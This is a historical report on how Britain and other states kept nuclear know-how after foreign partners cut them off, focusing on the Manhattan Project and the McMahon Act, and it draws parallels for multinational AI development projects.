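# What Broken Nuclear Partnerships Show About Recalling Shared Know-How

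## What a bomb programme needs, and what a partner can take back

Britain, France, China and Israel each built nuclear weapons after a foreign partner had stopped helping them. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that made the first atomic bombs, but a 1946 American law shut Britain out. French scientists worked in the wartime laboratory that Britain and Canada ran in Montreal, and then went home. The Soviet Union trained Chinese scientists and supplied equipment in the 1950s, but had pulled out its specialists by August 1960. France helped Israel build a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, but reduced that help around 1960.

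The four cases bear on what a state keeps when it leaves, or is expelled from, a partnership to share a difficult technology.

| State | Partner that stopped helping | When | First weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | United States | 1946 | Test in October 1952 |
| France | Britain, Canada and the United States | Scientists had left Montreal by 1946 | Test in February 1960 |
| China | Soviet Union | 1959 to 1960 | Test in October 1964 |
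| Israel | France | Around 1960 | No acknowledged test; estimates point to 1966 or 1967 |

The gap between the last two columns ranges from about four years for China to about fourteen for France. Each gap includes everything that happened in between, including years in which a government had not yet decided to build a bomb, so it does not measure the delay the cutoff caused.

In this report, a *cutoff* is a partner's decision to stop supplying information, people, equipment or materials to a programme it had been helping. A *recall* is when the partner takes back something it has already shared, or makes it useless. A cutoff ends future sharing but may leave the recipient with everything it has already received. All four states experienced a cutoff. Whether any of them also experienced a recall depends on what they had received and which part of a bomb programme it served.

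### The stages of a programme

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither can be mined in usable form, so a programme has to make one of them.

Both kinds of bomb material start from uranium, so a programme first needs a supply of ore and the means to refine it. It can then take either of two routes, or both. The enrichment route raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a fast chain reaction and makes up less than one percent of natural uranium. The early programmes did this mainly by gaseous diffusion. They pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers again and again, and the lighter atoms got through slightly more readily at each pass. The other route uses a reactor to turn some of the uranium into plutonium. Workers then separate the plutonium chemically from the highly radioactive fuel, a step called reprocessing.

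Once a programme has fissile material, or is on the way to getting it, it needs a weapon design, which draws on physics, metallurgy, explosives and electronics. Testing comes last and shows whether the design works, but a state can skip it, so the Israeli date in the table has to be an estimate. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, written for the US Congress in 1993, judged that a state could field a workable weapon with a reasonably assured yield without a test. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima untested because it did not have enough uranium-235 to spare.

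These stages differ enormously in size. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), some 80 percent of the roughly $1.9 billion spent on the project to the end of 1945 went on the sites that produced fissile material. The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost $512 million, and the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, cost $390 million. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4 percent. By 1945, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, Oak Ridge had about 75,000 inhabitants and Los Alamos 6,000.

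The exact proportions are not a reliable guide to other countries, because the Americans were in a hurry and paid for several methods of enrichment and for plutonium production at once, while a later programme could pick one route. But the ranking still applied half a century later, when the Office of Technology Assessment called the production of nuclear material the greatest single obstacle for most would-be nuclear states. It estimated that the cheapest open route to one bomb a year would cost about $200 million. Iraq, which pursued several enrichment methods in secret, had spent many billions.

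Uranium supply, enrichment, reactors and reprocessing need mines and large plants, while weapon design needs mainly knowledge. Testing falls between the two, since it needs a site, instruments and people who can interpret the results. Design is still difficult, and physicists on the Manhattan Project underestimated it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought the work there would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

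Production plants take specialised knowledge as well as money and concrete. Wellerstein points out that physicists around the world already knew the basic ideas behind chain reactions, reactors and enrichment before 1945. The official American accounts left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how of the plants. A partner who helps with a plant therefore passes on knowledge along with hardware, perhaps the knowledge that is hardest to find elsewhere.

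### Explicit and tacit knowledge

*Know-how* is the knowledge needed to make something work in practice. Some of it is *explicit*, meaning that people can write it down and copy it, as drawings, data or computer code. The rest is *tacit*, meaning skill and judgement that people learn by doing a thing or by working beside someone who can already do it. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) uses definitions from MacKenzie and Spinardi, in which explicit knowledge can be passed on "by impersonal means", such as documents and files, and tacit knowledge cannot, or not effectively.

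The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". The cyclotron is an example from outside weapons work. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on this new particle accelerator, but other laboratories that read them often still could not build one. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the time, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure that a cyclotron in Washington would work. Dennis uses the episode in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* to argue that moving skilled people matters even more than training them.

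Dennis also points out that what counts as tacit changes with time, which complicates the definition. Copying DNA by the polymerase chain reaction once took a technician with "golden hands", but today a laboratory buys a machine with that skill built in and learns to operate it. A state that loses its teachers may therefore be able to buy, some years later, part of what they would have taught.

Scholars disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters for bombs in particular. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, go furthest, arguing that if designers died out without successors, the weapons would in a sense be "uninvented". Dennis argues more mildly that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer, but can still succeed.

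### What a partner supplies, and whether it can get it back

A partner can supply documents, trained people, equipment, materials and continuing advice. For each, we can ask whether the partner can stop supplying it, whether the partner can take back what it has already supplied and, if not, whether it can make that useless.

**Documents.** A government can stop sharing documents overnight. The US McMahon Act of 1946 made it a crime to pass "restricted data" to any foreign country, and *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (2008) describes technical cooperation with Britain as absent until 1948 and extremely limited until 1955. A ban on new transfers does not affect papers a partner already holds. The supplier can ask for them back, but it cannot be sure nobody copied them or make readers forget them. Documents also stay useful for a long time. Carrigan notes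 that a 1960 report on centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, later helped Iraqi engineers. A document is useless mainly when its reader lacks the skill or plant to apply it, and the supplier cannot control that once the reader starts learning.

**Trained people.** A supplier can order its own specialists home, but not the other country's citizens whom it has taught, who live at home and can teach others. Shen and Xia, historians who worked from Chinese and Russian archives, date the Soviet recall of all specialists on China's weapons programme to August 1960. Carrigan finds that a country's own scientists matter more than foreign ones. States that succeed, or get far, almost never recruit foreigners for important parts of the work; they send their own scientists abroad in the early years and then bring them back. South Africa had five laboratory heads who had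 trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. In China's case, the Soviet Union also could not take back training received elsewhere. According to the Nuclear Museum, Qian Sanqiang, whom some call the father of the Chinese bomb, spent over a decade in Paris with the physicists Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie before returning to Beijing in 1948.

**Equipment.** A supplier can easily withhold equipment that is still in its own country. In June 1959, for example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew a promise to give China a teaching model of an atomic bomb. Once equipment is installed abroad, the supplier needs the host's consent or force to take it back. If the plant depends on foreign spare parts, or on foreign staff who know its faults, the supplier can still let it go out of service by no longer sending them. This partial recall lasts only until the host learns to make the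 parts.

**Materials** such as uranium, heavy water (which some reactors need to run) and fissile material come in finite amounts, and a programme uses some of them up, so a cutoff does more damage here than anywhere else. Materials are also the easiest thing to take back in principle, since they sit in a known place and nobody can copy them. In practice, the supplier again needs the host to let it in. A supply cutoff also works only until the other side can produce its own materials. People with the right knowledge, as Carrigan puts it, "can make more materials".

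**Continuing advice.** When an adviser leaves, the programme keeps what it has already learned but immediately loses the adviser's help with new problems. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that experienced weapons scientists could speed up a programme greatly, chiefly by steering it away from designs that would not work. Experienced advisers can similarly help a programme avoid mistakes in its plants. Iranian engineers once lost a significant number of centrifuges before they found that technicians were assembling them with bare hands, leaving enough sweat on the parts to unbalance them. An experienced adviser could have told them to use gloves. Working it out alone probably set them back some weeks, Carrigan estimates.

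A partner can stop supplying all five, but it can reliably take back only its own staff and, with the host's consent, some materials and machines. The host keeps the copied documents and its own trained scientists, which a programme would use to replace the rest. This is a first reason to expect cutoffs to delay programmes more often than they end them, though a state with the people and the documents may still lack the money, the ore or the will.

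Lists of promised aid are an unreliable guide to what a partner delivered, which has to be established before asking what it took back. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has argued that nuclear aid lets a state skip stages of design and pick up tacit knowledge from more advanced scientists. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* disputes this for China, citing research by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng on cases where the Soviet Union failed to deliver what it had agreed to, or delivered it only vaguely. Shen and Xia conclude that Soviet aid nonetheless laid the foundation of the programme.

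### Why planners of joint AI projects study these cases

A *joint AI project* is a programme in which several states pool money, people and computing power to develop advanced AI. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues propose one in which middle-sized economies would share computing centres, researchers and data. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines a US-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

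Three terms cover most of what such a project would hold. *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's total at about 75 percent. *Weights* are the numbers a trained model consists of, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. An *algorithmic insight* is a finding about how to train or run models better, and it is often short enough to remember. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that such findings could let others train powerful models with fewer resources. It suggests studying how the Manhattan Project kept its secrets, and it lists as an open problem how to limit the spread of an insight that has already got out, which is the AI version of the problem of recalling shared know-how.

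Planners have no broken-up joint AI project to learn from, so they look to nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. Some of the parallels are close enough to be useful. Chips, like fissile material, are scarce physical things that a supplier can withhold, and several proposals treat them that way. Ideas are harder to withhold. One of the reviewed works, by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key AI ideas would leak even under security as tight as that of Los Alamos. Hatz also lists differences: AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies build much of it, and it is digital and hard to detect. Hatz thinks a comparison can still be useful despite these differences, because planners can also learn from finding out why a nuclear measure would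 fail for AI.

Writers who use the wartime nuclear partnership as a precedent tend to leave out what happened after the war. Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out*, cites the allied scientists at Los Alamos as a reason for the United States to open its AI supercomputers to Britain and Australia. Within a year of the war's end, the McMahon Act barred the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain.

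In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force the shutdown of Fable 5, then the leading AI model, over a single weekend. Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) describes the loss of access abroad as collateral damage of a domestic decision about cybersecurity. Taylor's *What happens if America shuts off your AI* reports that Britain lost access even though it had signed a memorandum of understanding with the model's maker, Anthropic, in February. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Foreign users had reached the model over the internet and had never held its weights, so the United States had nothing to recall. A state whose own engineers had helped to train the model would have kept what they learned.

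## 1940 to 1946: What Britain learned in the Manhattan Project, and the law that shut it out

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic research, and it handed over its results before the two governments had agreed on any terms. The lead came from a calculation that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, made in March 1940. They found that one to ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, while other physicists had assumed it would take tons of uranium. They were free to work on the question because Britain classed them as enemy aliens and kept them off the university's secret radar project.

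Their memorandum prompted the government to set up a committee of senior scientists, code-named Maud. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, drafted its report of July 1941, which listed the steps to a uranium bomb and predicted that one could be ready by the end of 1943. Winston Churchill and the chiefs of staff had accepted the report's recommendations by September. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, counts Britain as the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb.

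Britain sent the report to Washington, where it made little impression at first. Mark Oliphant, head of the Birmingham group, flew over in August 1941, found that vital information had not reached the leading American physicists, and told them himself. On 9 October Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, used the British findings to brief President Franklin Roosevelt, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Two days later Roosevelt wrote to Churchill proposing that they correspond on the subject.

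The Americans also offered a joint project, but the British did not take it up. Brown attributes this to their confidence in their scientific lead and their failure to see what the plants would cost. Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, had another reason. He wrote that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to everyone else, and that Britain should not put itself at the mercy of a neighbour, however trusted. British officials also cited worries about American security, although at that point Soviet spies were inside the British project and not yet the American one.

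Britain's lead did not last. It was soon spending about £430,000 a year on research and development, while the Americans were spending £8.75 million and had awarded construction contracts worth £100 million. On 30 July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, as the British project was code-named, warned Churchill that its pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain, which still had something to bring to a merger, would soon have little or nothing.

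Part of the trouble was that the Americans already had the most valuable British results, including the Maud report. Britain could refuse to send more, but it was the first partner to find that it could not recall atomic knowledge it had already shared.

### The first cutoff, 1942 to 1943

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in June 1942 to share everything. Nobody wrote the agreement down, so the Americans running the project could be unaware of it, or pretend to be (Kimball 2007, *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*).

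By December James Conant, the president of Harvard and a close colleague of Bush, thought the United States no longer much needed the British. In a letter reproduced in *Conant on the role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012), he asked Bush to settle the terms of exchange before the Army began building plants on a large scale. Conant argued that it would be hard to share research freely while restricting development, because the line between the two was "nebulous". The committee overseeing the project also asked for clear instructions, in a report of 15 December now in the National Security Archive.

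That month Roosevelt approved a rule that Britain would receive only information it could use during the war, even if this slowed the American work. Bush later described the policy as giving information to people who "need it and can use it now". As Bush had told Roosevelt, Britain had no large-scale programme at home, so the rule excluded it from most of what the Americans were learning about production.

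The British retaliated by withholding their own information and scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. In a February 1943 telegram that the State Department later published, Churchill complained that the US War Department wanted information about British experiments but refused to share any about its own.

Officials in London estimated what it would take to build a bomb without American help. A gaseous diffusion plant might cost £3 million to research and up to £50 million to build. A reactor for plutonium would have to be built in Canada and could take five years. They expected to need 20,000 workers, many of them highly skilled, and half a million tons of steel. They all recommended approaching the Americans again first. British physicists knew as much after the cutoff as before, but Britain could not spare the labour and steel for production plants in wartime, so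 the cutoff gave Washington leverage.

Restricting exchange with Britain hurt the American project too. The contractor for the diffusion plant still wanted British comments on the design, and by March 1943 Conant had decided that help from Chadwick and a few others was worth the risk of showing them weapon secrets. By the time British experts saw the diffusion work that autumn, the companies' schedules were so tight that their engineers could no longer adopt proposals that required major changes.

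Churchill and Roosevelt ended the quarrel at Quebec on 19 August 1943. In the preamble to the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they promised to pool British and American brains and resources, and accepted that "a far greater expense" had fallen on the United States. They agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling anyone else about it. A Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members would oversee the work.

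Britain was back in the partnership, but with no general right to learn how the large plants worked. The terms kept the distinction between research and plants that Conant had found so hard to draw. Scientists in the two countries who were researching the same part of the problem would exchange everything. Information on the design, construction and operation of large plants would be shared only through what a State Department summary quotes as "ad hoc arrangements", which needed the committee's approval.

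### What British scientists saw, stage by stage

The British Mission, as the visiting scientists were known, had very different access at different sites.

| Stage | What the British saw | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium supply | Joint buying of ore with the United States and Canada | Little of importance |
| Gaseous diffusion | Design of the American plant and its barriers | The finished plant in operation |
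| Electromagnetic enrichment | All the work at Berkeley and Oak Ridge | Little of importance |
| Reactors | Data from American research reactors | The production reactors at Hanford |
| Plutonium chemistry and metallurgy | Almost nothing | Separation at Hanford and the metalwork at Los Alamos |
| Weapon design | Most divisions of Los Alamos | The plutonium work above |
| Testing and effects | The Nagasaki bombing, surveys of both cities, and the 1946 Bikini tests | Tests after 1946 |

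The British came closest to the weapon at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had wanted them to work as a separate group under Chadwick, who would assign their tasks. The laboratory soon dropped that plan and placed them in its own divisions, next to Americans doing the same jobs. That decision probably mattered more than any other to what Britain later kept, because it let the visitors pick up tacit knowledge as well as results.

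The British mission at Los Alamos had only about two dozen members in a laboratory of several thousand, but four became group leaders. Frisch led the group on critical assemblies, which measured how much fissile material would sustain a chain reaction. Peierls led the group on implosion hydrodynamics, part of the theory behind the plutonium bomb. Egon Bretscher ran experiments for a future hydrogen bomb, and George Placzek's group studied composite weapons. Hans Bethe, the head of the Theoretical Division, later called the mission's collaboration with the division "absolutely essential", while Groves thought British help "helpful but not vital". Groves may have been right that the project did not depend on the British, but Bethe's account is better evidence of what they learned because he supervised many of them.

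William Penney, an expert on explosions, saw how the bomb was used after its design was finished. He studied how to assess a bomb's effects, sat on the committee that chose the target cities, watched the Nagasaki bombing from an observation aircraft and then helped to survey the damage. Eight British scientists also took part in the American tests at Bikini Atoll in the summer of 1946.

The British brought their own knowledge of gaseous diffusion. A group at Oxford had devised a process in 1940, and the engineering firm Metropolitan-Vickers had built prototype machines. In December 1943 Wallace Akers, the director of Tube Alloys, brought fifteen experts to New York to review the American plant, K-25. The plant's builders had to choose between two kinds of porous barrier. One was made of powdered nickel and drew on British technology. The British judged it the better barrier but doubted that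 it would be ready in time. Groves chose it anyway. The only company that made the powder was in Wales, and it had supplied 5,000 tons by mid-1945.

The mission also predicted that, barring a miracle, K-25 would not reach full production before the end of 1946. The Americans took offence, and most of the British went home in January 1944. K-25 was producing enriched uranium by June 1945. The forecast was wrong partly because Groves had used the British report to lower the enrichment the plant had to reach. Even so, it suggests that people who understood the process well could misjudge how fast American industry would get it working. The few British scientists who stayed on with the plant's designers had all left by September 1944, so they missed the start-up, when operators learn what a plant does in practice.

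The electromagnetic project, which separated uranium isotopes with magnets, had no such gaps and gave Britain its fullest access. The British mission there grew to 35 people, Oliphant served in effect as deputy to the project's leader, Ernest Lawrence, and most of the group stayed until the war ended. But British scientists had mostly favoured gaseous diffusion, which suggests that the knowledge a partner shares most freely may not be what a departing member will want.

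The Americans held back most on plutonium. In 1944 Groves agreed to supply heavy water to the Montreal Laboratory, where British, Canadian and French scientists were planning a reactor. The scientists could have data from the research reactors at Argonne and Oak Ridge, but nothing from the production reactors at Hanford and no information about plutonium itself. At Los Alamos, too, plutonium chemistry and metallurgy were the fields closed to the British. Britain therefore knew least about making plutonium in quantity and working it as a metal.

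### Promises that Congress had not seen

The British hoped that the partnership would outlast the war. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, the president's home, that "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement" (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944).

According to *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush heard a few days later, with Cherwell in the room, that Roosevelt favoured complete interchange with Britain after the war. Bush privately feared that this would cause trouble unless the two governments also considered the rest of the world. In the *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush complained that Roosevelt had negotiated post-war relations without the advice of the Americans who had studied the subject.

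According to Brown, Roosevelt never showed the paper to any member of the government. After Roosevelt's death in April 1945, officials could not find the American copy. Someone had filed it among the papers of the president's naval aide, apparently thinking that tube alloys had to do with naval guns. The British sent a photocopy, and Groves questioned whether it was genuine.

President Harry Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, signed a fresh statement in November 1945 calling for "full and effective cooperation". A longer memorandum that Groves and Anderson signed alongside it limited that cooperation to basic scientific research. On 20 April 1946 Truman told Attlee that the statement did not oblige the United States to help Britain design, build or run an atomic plant. Cooperation on plants had broken down more than three months before Congress passed a law against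 it. Britain fared better on uranium because it had a claim on the ore from the Belgian Congo, and Chadwick and Groves agreed to split the supply equally.

### How the McMahon Act became a secrecy law

Congress was meanwhile arguing about who should control atomic energy. The Army favoured the May-Johnson bill, which many scientists opposed because it would have kept the military in charge of research. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative that put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in control. Its first version promised "free dissemination of basic scientific information", according to the Department of Energy's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*. Groves opposed McMahon's bill, partly because he thought it was too weak on security.

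The Senate committee was still holding hearings when a Soviet spy ring in Canada became public in February 1946. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal Laboratory. The case gave opponents of exchange an example of a partner's scientist passing secrets to the Soviet Union. According to Brown, the title of the bill's Section 10 then changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

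The spy case was probably not the only cause. The Department of Energy's account stresses a wider distrust of Soviet intentions, which hardened attitudes over several months. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* attributes the heavy penalties for spreading secrets to last-minute changes. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July. Truman signed it on 1 August.

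The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, as the US Congress passed it, defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission judged safe to publish. Knowledge about civilian reactors was therefore restricted from the start. The Act also barred any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards against atomic weapons existed.

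The penalties depended on intent:

- Anyone who disclosed restricted data intending to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it.
- Anyone who did so intending to give an advantage to "any foreign nation" could face up to twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine.
- Anyone who merely had reason to believe that the disclosure would have either effect could face up to ten years and a $10,000 fine.

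Sharing restricted data was a capital crime only if the person meant to harm the United States, a condition some accounts omit. The second and third provisions mattered more for Britain, because Congress made no exception for allies. An American engineer who helped a former British colleague with a plant problem risked a long prison sentence.

Other sections barred the Commission from giving fissile material to any foreign government, and barred anyone subject to American law from taking part, directly or indirectly, in producing it abroad. Congress told the Commission to recall fissile material from domestic users who broke the rules, but it included no equivalent provision for information.

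The Act clashed with what Roosevelt had promised at Quebec and Hyde Park, but under its terms only treaties that the Senate had approved, or agreements that Congress approved in future, could override it. The UK Parliament lists the Quebec Agreement as a treaty in force from the day it was signed, but the Senate had never voted on it, and Kimball writes that Congress did not learn of it until 1947.

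According to a reference article, *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Senator McMahon assured Churchill in 1952 that Congress would never have passed the law if it had known of the agreement. That is hard to believe as it stands, because senior members of Congress were horrified when they did learn that the agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. Truman had also refused to help with British plants before the Act passed. Disclosure might have won Britain an exemption or some delay, but it might just as easily have provoked Congress to cancel the agreement sooner.

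### The last British scientist leaves

Members of the British Mission began going home in December 1945. Peierls left Los Alamos in January 1946. Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist whom the laboratory's new director had asked to stay on, left in June. The Act then obliged all remaining British government employees to leave. They lost access even to papers they had written days earlier. Ernest Titterton, who had arrived with Frisch in the first British party in December 1943, stayed under a special dispensation until 12 April 1947. Carson Mark, a Canadian government employee, also stayed and became head of the Theoretical Division that year.

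Taking a paper away from its author was about as close as the Americans came to recalling what they had shared, and it recovered only the document. The people who went home remembered how Los Alamos had organised the work, which approaches had failed and how the bombs had performed. American courts could do little in practice to stop them telling colleagues in Britain. The Act also could not undo Fuchs's earlier disclosures to the Soviet Union, which Brown thinks do much to explain the Soviet test of 1949.

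The Act could stop Britain from getting new American results, fissile material and help from American engineers. It was most effective where wartime restrictions had already kept British scientists out. They had never had the Hanford data or worked with plutonium metal at Los Alamos, and after 1946 no American could legally fill those gaps. In January 1947 Britain secretly decided to build its own bomb, which it would make from plutonium.

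## 1947 to 1958: How Britain finished its bomb and regained American cooperation

Britain had picked plutonium, the bomb material it knew least about. The scientists who had worked in the United States argued for it because it was the more efficient explosive, but colleagues who had stayed at home preferred uranium-235. Cost decided the matter. Officials estimated that a reactor and separation plant to make plutonium for fifteen bombs a year would cost about £20 million, while estimates for a gaseous diffusion plant to make uranium-235 were £30 million or £40 million.

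Ministers approved the plutonium works in December 1945 but did not decide to build a bomb until 8 January 1947. Six of them made that decision at a meeting that, as Brown notes, excluded the main economic ministers. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain should not "acquiesce in an American monopoly".

Lord Portal, the wartime head of the Royal Air Force, ran the programme under the cover name High Explosive Research. John Cockcroft, who had directed the Montreal Laboratory, took charge of research at Harwell, near Oxford, and Penney led the design of the bomb. Both men had worked in the wartime partnership. Christopher Hinton, who was in charge of building the factories, was an engineer from the chemical company ICI and had run munitions plants during the war.

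| Stage | Where the knowledge came from | First result |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactors | Wartime work in Montreal | August 1947 and July 1948 |
| Uranium metal | Wartime work by ICI, then a new plant | October 1948 |
| Production reactors | Mostly new, with some American advice | October 1950 |
| Plutonium separation | Wartime work in Montreal, then trials in Canada | February 1952 |
| Plutonium metalwork | New | 1951, with Canadian plutonium |
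| Weapon design | Reconstructed from experience at Los Alamos, with changes | October 1952 |
| Enrichment | Wartime work in both countries, plus one new process | 1953 |

Between 1946 and 1953 Hinton's organisation spent £72 million, Harwell almost £27 million and the weapons establishment a little over £9.5 million. Weapon design took about 9 percent of the money, roughly twice Los Alamos's share of Manhattan Project spending. Most of the rest went on the plants, which American engineers could no longer legally help with.

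### Reactors at Harwell and Windscale

Harwell's first reactor, GLEEP, started up on 15 August 1947. It was the first in Western Europe, and the government wanted it badly enough to divert steel meant for repairing Parliament, according to Martin-Haugh's *A history of particle and nuclear physics at Harwell and RAL*. A larger reactor, BEPO, followed in July 1948. British staff had designed it in Montreal in 1945 and 1946, and it closely resembled the air-cooled research reactor at Oak Ridge, whose data the Americans had shared during the war.

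The production reactors, or "piles", at Windscale on the Cumberland coast were much harder, because nobody in Britain had seen the ones at Hanford. Hinton's engineers first assumed they would cool the piles with water, as the Americans did. But a pile that suddenly lost its water could overheat disastrously. The Americans had built theirs far from any town, and the only places that remote in Britain were in the north and west of Scotland. By April 1947 Hinton had persuaded Portal to use gas instead. The engineers wanted helium, but they settled for air because most of the helium supply was American and the McMahon Act ruled out exports for weapons work.

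The piles also needed large blocks of graphite to slow the neutrons. Neutron bombardment displaces atoms in graphite, which distorts the blocks and stores energy in them. This is called the Wigner effect, and by 1946 it had almost completely shut down the Hanford reactors. Portal heard about the trouble, and when he visited the United States in May 1946, Groves advised him not to build a reactor at all.

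The British therefore knew of the danger, but not enough to design for it. In the early summer of 1948, three American reactor specialists came to Britain under a limited exchange agreement: Walter Zinn of the Argonne laboratory, George Weil of the Atomic Energy Commission and C. W. J. Wende of Hanford. Zinn's information led the British to redo their calculations and change the layout of the graphite blocks, which workshops were already machining. This is good evidence of what the cutoff withheld, since one visit by people with production experience corrected a mistake that the British, despite their knowledge of physics, had been about to build into both piles.

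Staff found another mistake in 1950 while preparing the first pile for operation. Its core contained too much neutron-absorbing material. They trimmed metal from the fins of the fuel cartridges on the spot because the schedule didn't allow for sending them back to the factory (Lowry 2017, quoting the official historian Lorna Arnold). The pile started up in October 1950 and its twin in June 1951. Neither produced as much plutonium as planned because the design calculations were faulty. Data from Hanford might have exposed the errors earlier, although the American reactors there were water-cooled and would have been an imperfect guide to Britain's air-cooled piles.

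### Making plutonium and enriched uranium

Chemical separation went better, and the British may have gained from having to find their own method. The Hanford process recovered the plutonium but left the uranium in a form that was hard to reuse. A team at the Montreal Laboratory devised a process that could recover both, and tested it by extracting 20 milligrams of plutonium from an irradiated American fuel rod. Hinton had to build a factory based on that experiment.

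After 1946 the team's only source of irradiated fuel to practise on was NRX, a Canadian reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. The first rods reached Britain in mid-1948, but Harwell had no full laboratory for handling such radioactive material until 1949, so the team ran a pilot plant at Chalk River until 1950. Gowing's *Canada's Plutonium Contribution*, the official history of the British programme, records a crisis of confidence in Britain as well as the pilot plant's eventual success. The Windscale separation plant was ready on schedule in April 1951, received its first irradiated fuel on 25 February 1952 and exceeded its production targets for twelve years.

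Britain had lost the United States as a partner but kept its other wartime partner, Canada. Canada supplied the fuel rods, a place to test the process and, eventually, some of the plutonium for the first bomb. The British case therefore does not show how fast a state can recover without outside help.

Enrichment contributed nothing to Britain's first bomb. The gaseous diffusion plant at Capenhurst, near Chester, cost £14 million. It began production in 1953 but did not make highly enriched uranium until 1954. The British experts who had reviewed the design of the American plant had left before it started up, but the most expensive documented setback came from the British engineers' own choice of an untried way to produce the uranium gas that feeds the process. The method performed badly when gas production began in February 1952, and redesigning the gas plant cost £250,000.

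### Penney's bomb and the Hurricane test

Nobody told Penney about the January decision until May 1947. By 1 July he had written a paper that described the American plutonium bomb in detail, divided the work of reproducing it into tasks and listed the questions that needed research. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the paper was roughly as detailed as the description Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union.

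Building a bomb from the paper took five more years. Penney had asked for 220 staff and by mid-1948 needed nearly 500. His team stayed as close to the American design as it could, and several members had the experience to do so.

The gaps in British knowledge matched the wartime restrictions. Metallurgists at Harwell cast their first piece of plutonium in 1951, using Canadian material, and only then could they confirm that their method was practical. The British mission had also taken no part in the American work on polonium, a short-lived radioactive element that the bomb required in tiny amounts. A special plant at Windscale began producing it in June 1952, barely in time for the test.

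After leaving Los Alamos, Fuchs became head of theoretical physics at Harwell. In 1948 he did nuclear calculations for Penney and worked out an untried alternative to part of the wartime design. The bomb that Britain tested differed from the American one in that part, so Penney's team was improving on the American design as well as copying it.

The British would have preferred to test the bomb at the American range in the Pacific. They turned to Australia in 1950, and its government formally agreed the following May. Windscale could not quite produce enough plutonium by the deadline of 1 August 1952, so Canadian plutonium made up the difference. On 3 October Penney's team exploded the bomb inside the frigate HMS *Plym*, off the Monte Bello Islands in Western Australia. The test, named Hurricane, had a yield of about 25 kilotons.

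Britain met its own target of late 1952, five years and nine months after the decision to go ahead. Leonard Owen, one of Hinton's senior engineers, later called the McMahon Act "probably one of the best things that happened" because it had forced the British to think for themselves, the UK Defence Journal reports. The separation plant supports Owen's view, but the piles, which he helped to design, are evidence against it. The Americans had exploded the same type of bomb seven years earlier, and they tested a hydrogen bomb the month after Britain's test.

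### What Britain could buy with uranium

The cutoff was never complete, because Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans needed. Under the equal split that Chadwick and Groves had agreed, Britain had received 1,350 long tons by the end of 1946. Another 1,400 tons arrived in 1947, before Britain had a plant that could use them, and went into a growing stockpile at Springfields in Lancashire. The American programme, meanwhile, was critically short of ore.

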